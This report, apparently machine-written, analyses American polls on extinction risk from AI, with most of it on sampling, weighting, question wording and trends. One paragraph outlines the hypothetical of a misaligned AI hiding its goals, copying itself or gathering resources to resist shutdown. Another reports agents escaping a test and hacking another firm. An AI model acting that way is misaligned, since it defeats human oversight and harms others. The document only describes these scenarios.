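# Public Opinion on Extinction Risk from Advanced AI, and Why Societies Accept Technologies They Fear

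## What the question is, and how public opinion is measured

Public opinion on extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is what people outside the field believe about the chance that advanced AI kills all humans, how much that chance worries them, and what they want governments and companies to do about it. American pollsters now ask about it often. At the end of September 2026, 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

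The same public is using AI more. Six months earlier, a Quinnipiac University Poll release also titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that AI use was rising while views of it soured. TechSpot noted that 27 percent of adults in that survey had never used an AI tool, down from 33 percent in April 2025. Few voters treat AI as a top political issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presented a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026, in which 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct and 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. Why people go along with a technology that many of them fear is a real puzzle, but part of it comes from loose terms and the limits of what polls can measure.

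### The terms and the argument

In this report, extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI kills all humans. Existential risk also includes outcomes where people survive but permanently lose most of their control over their future, or most of its potential. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks.

The argument that such a system could escape control starts from how developers build AI. They train a system on large amounts of data and feedback instead of writing its goals line by line, and they cannot fully inspect the result, so it may pursue something slightly different from what they intended. With a weak system, people notice the mismatch and correct it. A system far more capable than its makers might work out that correction or shutdown would keep it from its goal, and then conceal the mismatch, copy itself elsewhere or acquire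 resources. Humans could die because they were in the way, even if the system bore them no malice. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues for the strong version, that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals that conflict with human ones and that humans would easily lose such a conflict. Sceptics dispute most of the steps, including whether trained systems have goals in the relevant sense and whether anyone is close to building a superintelligence.

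### Belief, worry, priority and acceptance

People tend to use "fear of AI" to mean five different things. Believing that extinction is possible is a weak claim, since most people would say the same of extinction by an asteroid. Thinking it likely is a judgement of probability, although pollsters usually offer words such as "likely" or "high risk" instead of numbers. Worry is a feeling, and people can worry about events they think improbable, as nervous flyers do. Priority is how a concern ranks against others, and someone can worry a good deal about AI but more about the rent. Acceptance is behaviour, namely whether people let the technology go ahead.

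The gaps between these are large. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026, 33 percent of adults saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. About two weeks earlier, more than twice that share told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival. A person can consistently be concerned about human survival without thinking the risk of extinction is high.

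Opposition to AI need not come from fear of extinction either. In the ABC poll, 66 percent opposed building new data centers in the United States, so at least half of the opponents did not rate the extinction risk as high. In Jain's figures, a quarter of voters called extinction likely without ranking AI as a top issue, which leaves only about 2 percent who did both. Most of the 6 percent who prioritised AI therefore had some other reason, though rounding could affect this comparison because the figures are so small.

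Acceptance means letting a technology go ahead, and it covers at least four states of mind. Some people approve of the technology; half of the adults in the ABC poll said AI was good for them personally, though 57 percent called it bad for society. Others are indifferent, meaning they never care enough about the matter to act on it. Jain's title places a quarter of voters in this group, which somewhat overreads the data, because a voter who ranked AI third would also be counted. His explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see an effect in their own lives.

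Other people are resigned to AI. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed about AI, brought up the film *Terminator* and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He expects AI to evolve whatever he does. Still others would refuse AI if they could, but their employer installs the software or no candidate on their ballot would restrain it. In the ABC poll, 49 percent trusted neither party to handle AI.

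It is hard to tell people who are resigned to AI from people who would refuse it if they had a way to. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, a majority expected someone to develop superhuman AI, while nearly three-quarters of adults favoured slow and heavily regulated development. Those respondents might have given up, or they might be waiting for a law to support. Usage figures help even less, because they count both enthusiasts and reluctant employees as users. The distinction matters for prediction because a credible plan for slowing AI down could sway people who are resigned, but would do little to sway people who like the product.

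### The public warnings, 2023 to 2026

Philosophers and computer scientists had published versions of the argument well before 2023, but it reached a mass audience that spring. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter. Its signatories called for all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Their concerns included propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as "loss of control of our civilization", so the letter was only partly about extinction. More than 30,000 people had signed by the end of the six months, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

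The next warning was only about extinction. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on AI risk, released a one-sentence statement asking the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The public was now also hearing the warning from people who sold AI, because the heads of three leading AI companies had signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed.

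The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared on 16 September 2025. Five weeks later, a coalition including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon called for a ban on developing superintelligence, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could proceed safely and the public strongly supported it. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, has since listed 134,015 signatures.

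In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company had known at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Nobody died, and a break-in during a test is far from extinction, but the incident gave the public a real case of AI systems acting outside the limits their developers had set.

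The most concentrated run of warnings so far came in September 2026. The Straits Times reported that a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit over fears that AI could be on a path to wipe out humanity, and that his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10 percent. Amodei then published an essay in favour of slowing down. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer SpaceXAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself, according to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. President Trump rejected a slowdown, citing competition with China, and called the warnings a "hoax".

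The timing of these events affects how to read the polls. Politico's poll ran on 13–15 September, CBS News's ran on 16–18 September, and the Reuters/Ipsos poll ended on 20 September, all while the story was still developing. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of respondents said they had followed the news of companies calling for a slowdown. Jain's poll was taken before the summer's disclosures, so its low figure for priority may be out of date.

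### Samples, weights and margins of error

Pollsters find respondents in two main ways. For a probability sample, they pick telephone numbers, addresses or names at random, so that nearly every adult has a known chance of selection. Quinnipiac's March survey reached 1,397 adults by phone (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). Ipsos, which ran the ABC poll, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania use online panels whose members they recruit at random. Other online pollsters draw their samples from an opt-in panel, which is a pool of volunteers. YouGov, which polls for CBS News, invites readers to join its panel "and get paid" at the end of an article on its results (YouGov, 2026).

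Neither method produces a sample that exactly matches the country's population, so pollsters weight the answers. If a group makes up 20 percent of adults but 10 percent of respondents, each of its members counts double, and members of over-represented groups count for less than one. AP-NORC (2026), the research center that polls with the Associated Press, weights by age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and 2024 presidential vote. In the May 2026 survey by CBS News (2026) and YouGov, weights ranged from 0.1 to 5.0, so one respondent could count fifty times as much as another.

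The margin of error describes how far a survey result would typically differ from the figure for the whole population because of who happened to be sampled. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give some answer, the margin at 95 percent confidence is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The margin is largest when p is one half, and pollsters usually quote that maximum. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults. For a simple random sample of that size, the maximum is 1.96 × √(0.25/2,051) ≈ 0.0216, or about 2.2 percentage points.

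CBS News put the margin of error at 2.5 percentage points, compared with 2.16 for a simple random sample of the same size. The difference comes from weighting. When some respondents count for several others, the result depends more on who those few happen to be. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the design effect, the factor by which weighting and other features of the sample multiply the variance. Margins grow with the square root of the variance, so the design effect is the square of the ratio between the two margins, (2.5/2.16)², or about 1.3. The 2,051 interviews were therefore about as precise as 1,540 from a simple random sample.

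The May methodology statement gives enough detail to check the margin of error. CBS News multiplies the variance by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the multiplier is 1.64. Working backwards from the stated margin of 2.7 gives 1.57, which agrees after allowing for rounding. The same arithmetic works on other 2026 surveys, including one by the Pew Research Center (2026) and one by an advocacy group, the AI Policy Institute (*AI Toplines*, 2026).

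| Survey (2026) | Source of respondents | Respondents | Simple margin | Stated margin | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News, September | Opt-in online panel | 2,051 | 2.16 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| CBS News, May | Opt-in online panel | 2,064 | 2.16 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Pew Research Center, February | Online panel, some by phone | 5,119 | 1.37 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Quinnipiac, March, in Birnbaum | Telephone | 1,397 | 2.62 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
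| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Probability-based online panel | 1,320 | 2.70 | 3.48 | 1.7 |
| AIPI, June | Web panels, likely voters | 1,007 | 3.09 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

Annenberg publishes a design effect of 1.67, which matches the calculation. The design effect reflects how unevenly the pollster had to weight the responses. It doesn't measure whether the people who joined resemble those who did not, so a small design effect doesn't prove that a sample is good. The September CBS poll drew on volunteers, yet its design effect is lower than that of Annenberg's randomly recruited panel.

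Margins of error do not account for that second problem. CBS News states in its method note that its margin excludes "potential selection bias in panel participation". Weighting corrects only for the traits that the pollster weights by. If people who join online panels use AI more than others of the same age, education and vote, a weighted sample will still overstate AI use, and interviewing ten thousand of them would narrow the margin of error without reducing this bias. Careless answers are another problem, particularly for rare opinions, since a few people clicking at random can noticeably inflate a figure like 6 percent. AIPI adjusts its weights for whether respondents passed attention checks.

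The margin of error also doesn't cover the effects of wording. Fox News warns readers of its polls that the phrasing and order of questions can influence results, in addition to sampling error. These effects are probably a larger problem than sampling error for a subject as remote from daily experience as extinction. The 40-point gap between Quinnipiac's "concerned" and the ABC poll's "high risk" is more than ten times either survey's likely sampling error.

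Polls can show what people say when asked, and repeated polls can show how their answers change, but neither can establish why. Survey experiments randomly assign respondents different texts or questions, so they can show whether those differences affect the answers, though usually over minutes rather than years. Historical cases cover longer periods but rarely isolate a cause. Records of use, votes and protest show what people do, but not why.

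## What polls say about AI and human extinction, and how wording changes the answer

Four results from 2026 put the share of Americans who take the danger from AI seriously at 73, 63, 27 or 6 percent, depending on what the pollster asked. The highest comes from a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults on 24–27 September, which had a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. In that poll, 38 percent were very concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival and 35 percent were somewhat concerned, while 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

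The 63 percent comes from an online poll that Public First, a London research firm, ran for Politico. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that, of 2,064 adults surveyed, 17 percent called it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The stated margin of error of 2.2 points matches that of a simple random sample of the same size, so it probably leaves out the effect of weighting.

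Both low figures come from the poll that Jain presented in The Argument, an online magazine. The poll surveyed registered voters rather than all adults. This table's descriptions of the questions follow the published accounts, which partly paraphrase the questions.

| Poll (2026) | What respondents judged | Result | Sample | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Their concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | 1,202 adults | 24–27 September |
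| Politico/Public First, in Anadolu Agency | The risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate | 2,064 adults | 13–15 September |
| Jain | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely | 3,008 registered voters | 29 May–3 June |
| Jain | Their own top two issues | 6% named AI | Same voters | Same dates |

### How all four can be true

Different people answered the three polls, so we can't compare one person's answers across them. But a single set of opinions could produce all four results. For example, 100 adults could divide as follows.

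| Adults out of 100 | Concerned about survival? | Risk at least moderate? | Extinction likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 36 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10 | Yes | No | No |
| 27 | No | No | No |

The "yes" answers in the three columns total 73, 63 and 27. The ten people in the third row think the risk is small, but it still bothers them because the loss would be total. With about eight billion people alive, even a 1 percent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 80 million lives.

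The 36 people in the second row see a real risk of extinction but do not expect it to happen. A surgeon who warns of a moderate risk of complications is not predicting them. Similarly, a respondent who thinks AI has a 15 percent chance of destroying humanity could call that risk moderate, or even significant, without calling extinction likely.

Six percent of people would name AI among their top two issues if two of the 27 people in the top row did so, which is the overlap in Jain's poll, and four of the other 73 did so because of jobs or electricity bills. The remaining 25 people in the top row would then think extinction is likely but choose two other issues. That is harder to explain than the other steps. Part of the reason may be that the questions set no deadline, since the published accounts mention none. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in three hundred years has little reason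 to rank it above this year's grocery prices. Others may not have meant their answer literally.

Headline figures also depend on which answers are added together. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38 percent were very concerned, and in Politico's, 37 percent called the destruction of humanity almost certain or a significant risk. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of early October, 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction. These strong answers differ by at most five points, and most of the gap between the headline figures comes from adding people who were "somewhat" concerned or saw a "moderate" risk. The agreement may be partly luck, since concern and risk are different things, but it suggests that about a third of American adults hold a strong view of the danger and roughly another third hold a mild one.

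Headlines can report a judgement of risk as fear. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) did this, although a person can see a moderate risk without being afraid of it.

### Separating wording from time

Almost four months passed between Jain's poll and Quinnipiac's, so events could account for some of the gap. But when pollsters repeated a question in the same words, answers hardly changed. In surveys by the Pew Research Center (2026), 50 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2025, and 52 percent were in June 2026. In September, 53 percent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, a share the pollster described as little changed from March.

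Answers to different questions from the same period are much further apart. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026). Days after that poll's release, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults to select all the feelings they had about advances in AI from a list, and only 47 percent selected "concerned". Quinnipiac's respondents had to rate their concern on a scale, whereas YouGov's could select "cautious" or "skeptical" without selecting "concerned". Some of the 33-point gap may also come from comparing a telephone sample with an online panel.

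Several pollsters asked about AI and human extinction within a few weeks of each other in spring 2023. In May, 61 percent of Americans believed AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). A report by Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group that advises charities and funders, cited a YouGov poll in which 46 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. In the group's own April survey of 2,444 adults, 22 percent thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 4 percent chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. These results range from 4 to 61 percent, and no event that spring could plausibly have changed opinion that much.

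Jain's 27 percent is also far below an earlier result on likelihood. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll from October 2025, 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. The gap is more plausibly explained by "somewhat likely" attracting people with only a mild suspicion than by belief halving in under eight months while the warnings grew louder. The sample of registered voters may also have contributed. Jain's write-up does not print the answer options, so it is impossible to say how much each factor mattered.

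People's beliefs about extinction could still have changed over the summer of 2026. The questions that Pew and Quinnipiac repeat are about AI in general, and Pew's latest survey ended in June. Jain would have to ask the same question again to find out whether 27 percent is still right.

Changing the wording does not always change the result. In April 2023, YouGov tested three ways of asking about a six-month pause in some AI development, including one that did not mention the open letter calling for it. Support was between 58 and 61 percent in all three. An earlier YouGov poll that did mention the letter had found 69 percent support, so the difference between the two polls was larger than the difference among the three wordings.

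### Questions about concern

Questions about how concerned people are are simple, and almost everyone can answer them, but the same answer can mean different things. Rethink Priorities objected to YouGov's 2023 version, which asked about concern over "the possibility" that AI would end the human race, because respondents could be reporting how probable they thought the outcome was, how terrible it would be, or how anxious they felt. A person who puts the chance at 1 percent and a person who puts it at 60 percent could both sincerely say "very concerned".

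To measure worry alone, Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and society. An estimated 72 percent worried only a little or not at all. Although the question covered every kind of negative effect, the 28 percent who worried a fair amount or more were far fewer than the 46 percent YouGov had found concerned about the end of the human race. Many people who tell a pollster they are concerned evidently don't worry much from day to day.

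The objection is a good one, but YouGov's 2023 polling suggests that severity alone doesn't drive the answers. If people were mainly reporting how bad extinction would be, nearly everyone should have been very concerned. Only 18 percent were, and another 28 percent were somewhat concerned. Those shares are almost identical to the 17 percent who thought extinction from AI very likely and the 27 percent who thought it somewhat likely. Either people's concern quite closely followed how likely they thought extinction was, or they answered both questions from the same general feeling about AI.

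A defender of the concern question can also reply that an ambiguous question still tracks change. If people misread it the same way each time, the misreading cancels out when one poll is compared with the next. But dramatic news could alter how people read the question. After a widely reported accident, for example, respondents might picture extinction more vividly and report more concern without thinking it more likely. Pollsters who repeated the question would see that concern had risen, but couldn't tell whether people thought extinction was more likely or were reading the question differently.

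### Probabilities in words and numbers

Asking how likely extinction is avoids confusing likelihood with severity, but people can take words like "likely" to mean different probabilities. Answers also depend on the deadline, and when a poll doesn't give one, each respondent has to choose their own. When Rethink Priorities asked the same people about two periods, 9 percent thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely in the next ten years, and 22 percent thought so for the next fifty.

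In June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and used 2,407 responses to estimate the answers of the whole adult population. The average was 26 percent. The median was 15 percent, meaning that half of adults would give about that number or less, and the most common answer was around 1 percent. These figures differ because many people give very low numbers and a minority give very high ones. Quoting only the average would wrongly suggest that a typical American puts the chance at about 26 percent.

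Averages are especially unreliable for small probabilities because an answer can be far too high but only slightly too low, so errors don't cancel out. Suppose 100 people all believe the chance is 1 percent. Ninety say so, but the other ten have no feel for percentages and write 50, meaning "who knows". The average is then (90 × 1 + 10 × 50)/100 = 5.9 percent, almost six times what everyone believes. The median is still 1 percent, so it is safer to quote, although it also fails if enough people guess.

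A whole-number scale is also too coarse for very small risks. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in ten thousand has to choose between 0, which sounds like certainty that it won't happen, and 1, which is a hundred times too high. An estimated 13 percent of adults would answer exactly zero. When Rethink Priorities offered words instead of numbers in April, an estimated 66 percent said that extinction was "not at all likely". The April questions covered shorter periods, which accounts for some of the difference, but many people who say "not at all likely" must still mean a chance above zero.

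Rethink Priorities warned that respondents may not understand what different percentages imply, and that the question's format could easily influence their answers. It recommended publishing the whole distribution of answers.

### Lists and open answers

Pollsters can also ask people to compare causes of extinction. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) gave 1,128 adults a list of causes and asked them to choose up to three as the most likely.

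| Cause | Chosen by |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% |
| Global warming or climate change | 34% |
| A pandemic | 26% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% |
| Robots or artificial intelligence | 16% |
| A volcano, tsunami or similar event | 15% |
| A religious apocalypse | 12% |
| Loss of the world's bees | 11% |
| A flare from the sun | 7% |
| Zombies | 3% |
| Invading aliens | 2% |

A list shows which causes people think are most likely, but not how likely they think each one is. Someone who thinks AI is quite likely to destroy humanity will leave it out if three other causes seem even more likely, and someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible can pick AI as the least unlikely cause. So the 16 percent is compatible with both the 53 percent in the Yahoo poll two months later and Jain's 27 percent.

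The 3 percent who picked a zombie apocalypse give a rough idea of how many answers are jokes or careless clicks, so a few points of any low figure on a similar survey could be noise. The 16 percent for AI is well above that level, but the 4 percent who picked AI in Rethink Priorities' survey of April 2023 is not, although Rethink Priorities had removed people who failed attention checks.

That survey let respondents name only the single most likely cause, and an estimated 42 percent chose nuclear war. Among the specific causes, only AI ranked below a pandemic, which got 8 percent. This format counts anyone who ranks AI second the same as someone who never considered it, so most of the difference between 4 percent in 2023 and 16 percent in 2025 probably comes from how many causes respondents could choose.

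Lists also suggest answers that respondents might not have thought of. To avoid this, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, asked people to write down the three causes of human extinction by 2100 that they thought most likely. Rethink Priorities reports that about 7 percent of Americans and 11 percent of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. When Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults a similar open question in the summer of 2024, 9 percent mentioned AI, compared with 58 percent for climate change and 42 percent for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction.

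Rethink Priorities compared its result with earlier YouGov polling in Britain that had people choose from a list. About 17 percent chose AI from the list, nearly twice as many as wrote it in themselves. For climate change, more people wrote it in (58 percent) than chose it from the list (38 percent). People who wrote their own answers almost always gave three, while those with a list seem to have picked about two, so every cause had a better chance of being named in the open format. AI was still named less often in that format, which suggests that many people find extinction from AI plausible once a pollster mentions it but would not think of it themselves.

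Embarrassment could have the same effect, since writing "robots" in an empty box may feel sillier than ticking it on a list. Rethink Priorities looked for embarrassment in its April 2023 survey by asking Americans what percentage of other people they thought would call extinction within ten years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18 percent and the median 13 percent, while 9 percent called it that likely themselves. People may have slightly understated their own worry, or they may have overestimated everyone else's.

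Open questions are also biased towards dangers that are familiar or in the news, and they miss others that people would take seriously after a moment's thought. They are probably the best of the five types for predicting what people will bring up at dinner or at a candidate's town hall, but they are a poor guide to how people would react if the danger became a regular part of public debate.

### Agreement and improvised answers

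Some respondents agree with almost any statement a pollster reads to them, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. For *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. They asked whether using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and separately whether it would make life worse. The answers can be used to estimate how much acquiescence affects polling on AI.

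Agreement with each statement was about ten points higher than disagreement with the other. While 45.4 percent agreed that AI would make life better, only 34.6 percent disagreed that it would make life worse. And 34.9 percent agreed that it would make life worse, while 25.9 percent disagreed that it would make life better. The shares in each pair would be equal if the statements were exact opposites and nobody agreed out of habit. The habit adds about ten points to agreement with each statement if habitual agreers would otherwise have been neutral, or about five if they would otherwise have disagreed. Both are upper estimates, because a thoughtful person might agree with both statements, believing that AI will improve life in some ways and damage it in others.

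Acquiescence matters most when people are asked whether they agree with a statement. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities showed Americans the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning, and an estimated 59 percent agreed with it while 26 percent disagreed. Subtracting five or ten points to correct for this would leave agreement close to half, still well ahead of disagreement. Quinnipiac's and Politico's respondents chose from scales instead, so acquiescence probably influenced them less. Scales have a different weakness, because people who are unsure can easily settle on an answer like "moderate."

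Some people may have no opinion until the pollster asks for one. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 13 percent offered no opinion on whether AI would do more good or harm in their day-to-day lives, but only about 2 percent had none on whether they were concerned about human survival. This is probably because "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give, not because people have firmer views about human survival than about their own daily lives. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 40 percent of adults said they understood the issues surrounding AI not very much or not at all.

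When people make up an answer on the spot, small details in the question can change it. In early 2023 a Monmouth University poll described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9 percent of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. Two or three months later Rethink Priorities asked a similar question and estimated 48 percent. It suggested that Monmouth's description might have made people imagine something hostile. In Rethink Priorities' poll 19 percent gave the neutral answer, compared with 46 percent in Monmouth's. Rethink Priorities had let people choose from more degrees of good and harm, but it could not say for certain what caused the differences.

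Some evidence suggests that attitudes are firmer than this. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, reports an October 2025 study in which 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI. A random half read a one-sentence definition of each problem, while the rest also read a longer description with examples. The longer text raised average concern by only 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that was not statistically significant.

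The same study suggests that those firmer attitudes are feelings about AI as a whole. People who were more concerned about one problem tended to be more concerned about all the others, and a single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in the ratings. People may therefore improvise an answer about extinction that still reflects a stable feeling about AI.

### Where extinction ranks among fears of AI

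In the Clearer Thinking study, misinformation worried people most, followed by scams and manipulation, then governments using AI to control their citizens, then job losses. Superintelligence ranked 13th of the 16 problems, just below people passing off AI work as their own and just above low-quality AI content.

The ranking makes concern about superintelligence look lower than the ratings do. Average concern about it was above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), as it was for every problem except the suffering of AI systems. Only the top three problems were clearly separated from those ranked lower, and many of the others were too close together to rank reliably with a sample of 403. The study also does not directly rank extinction. The one-sentence definition described an AI that surpasses humans and gains the power to shape civilization, "potentially in ways harmful to humanity", and only the longer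 description mentioned the end of all life on earth.

Quinnipiac's poll points in the same direction with a much larger and more representative sample. When people had to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. The 33 percent leaves out people who worry about both but worry more about human misuse. In a CBS News poll the same month, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Both answers to Quinnipiac's question can also include extinction, because a person using AI to build a weapon could kill as many people as an AI system acting alone.

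People also tend to see AI as a greater risk to society than to themselves. In the Clearer Thinking study, 43 percent were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and 2.4 percent were more concerned about their own lives. Eom and colleagues found that 48.6 percent of adults put the risk to society in the top two of five categories, while 24.1 percent rated the risk to themselves that high, so at least half of those who saw a high risk to society rated their own risk lower. Extinction would kill them too, so most of them were probably thinking of some other harm, or of an extinction they did not expect to live to see.

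## How attitudes have shifted, by period, party and country

In April 2026 Americans were about as concerned that AI would end the human race as they had been three years earlier, although concern had dropped by ten points in between. YouGov tracked this by repeatedly asking how concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Wording can shift a result by tens of points, so only questions repeated in the same words can measure change reliably. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* describes long-run, comparable opinion data on AI as rare, and names two other YouGov series among the exceptions.

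### Concern about the end of humanity, 2023 to 2026

The series starts with YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a poll taken less than two weeks after the open letter calling for a pause. YouGov repeated the question that November. The late 2024 result is from a YouGov survey reported by MarketingProfs, a trade publication. The next two results are from YouGov (2025), and the last is from a YouGov survey in spring 2026.

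| Survey dates | Very or somewhat concerned | Respondents | Change since previous reading (points) | Change needed to exceed sampling error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 | | |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 | −3 | 2.9 |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 | −7 | 4.6 |
| March 2025 | 37% | about 1,100 (assumed) | +1 | 5.2 |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 | +6 | 5.2 |
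| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% | 1,099 | +2 | 5.3 |

The last column accounts for sampling error in both readings being compared. Their variances add, so the threshold at 95 percent confidence is 1.96 × √(d × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + d × p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), where d is the design effect. The calculation uses a design effect of 1.65 for every survey, the value implied by YouGov's stated margin for April 2026. For the drop between November 2023 and late 2024, the threshold is 1.96 × √(1.65 × 0.43 × 0.57/1,989 + 1.65 × 0.36 × 0.64/1,110) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points.

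Only the seven-point fall is well above its threshold. The three-point fall in 2023 and the six-point rise in spring 2025 are so close to theirs that rounding could put them on either side. The changes over longer periods are more certain. Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, against a threshold of 3.7, and rose by nine points from then until April 2026, against a threshold of 5.2. Concern therefore very likely did fall and then recover, but the surveys don't show exactly when the recovery began.

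The share of people who answered "not sure" also affects the comparison. It was 18 percent in April 2026. If the 2023 figures are listed in the same order as the later ones, it was 13 percent in April 2023 and 11 percent in November. In that case, concern among people who gave an opinion fell from about 53 to 48 percent during 2023, a clearer drop than in the headline figures, and had fully recovered by April 2026.

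The preceding questions also differed between the surveys. In 2023 the question followed two others about AI, while in 2026 respondents had already rated their concern about harms such as deepfakes and weapons. This probably matters less than one might expect. A second YouGov poll in April 2023 used a different question order and did not ask people who thought extinction by AI impossible how concerned they were, and the result was again 46 percent.

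Americans also grew more worried about effects of AI other than extinction in early 2025. The share who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025, according to YouGov. Between March and June, the shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, lost creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose by five points. When YouGov drew a new sample in April 2026, 46 percent expected a negative effect on society, and none of the four concerns had changed by more than a point since June. The earlier increases were therefore evidently not the result of a June sample that happened to include too many worried people.

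Differences by age changed more than the overall level of concern. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. Three years later the figures were 43 and 44 percent. The 2026 survey included only 283 people under 30 and 209 over 64, so both figures are imprecise, but sampling error is unlikely to explain why a 30-point gap disappeared. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) indicates that young people have not become more relaxed about AI in general. Their worry may have shifted to other aspects of AI, or older people may have since heard a warning that reached young people first.

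In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned. The figure for all adults was between the two, unless moderates fell outside that range. Overall concern may therefore have risen further since April, but these figures are not enough to establish that it did.

### Why one series stays flat while another rises

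Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 37 percent were more concerned than excited, and 38 percent were in 2022. The share jumped to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent in the three years since, according to Pew Research Center (2026). The most recent wave had a margin of error of 1.8 points, and two waves with that margin would have to differ by about 2.5 points to exceed sampling error, so the differences since 2023 are too small to show a change in opinion.

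The jump in concern in 2023 came mostly from people with mixed feelings. The share who were equally concerned and excited fell by ten points that year, while the share who were more excited than concerned fell by five.

Negative views of AI appear to be rising in a newer Reuters/Ipsos series, which has asked since March 2026 whether AI is having a positive or negative effect on society. In the poll that ended on 20 September, 39 percent answered negative, up from 36 percent in August and the highest share so far, The Straits Times reported. If August's poll was about as large as September's, which had 1,277 respondents, the results would have to differ by about 3.8 points to be statistically significant, and by more after allowing for weighting. The one-month rise could therefore be chance, although it fits the timing of September's warnings.

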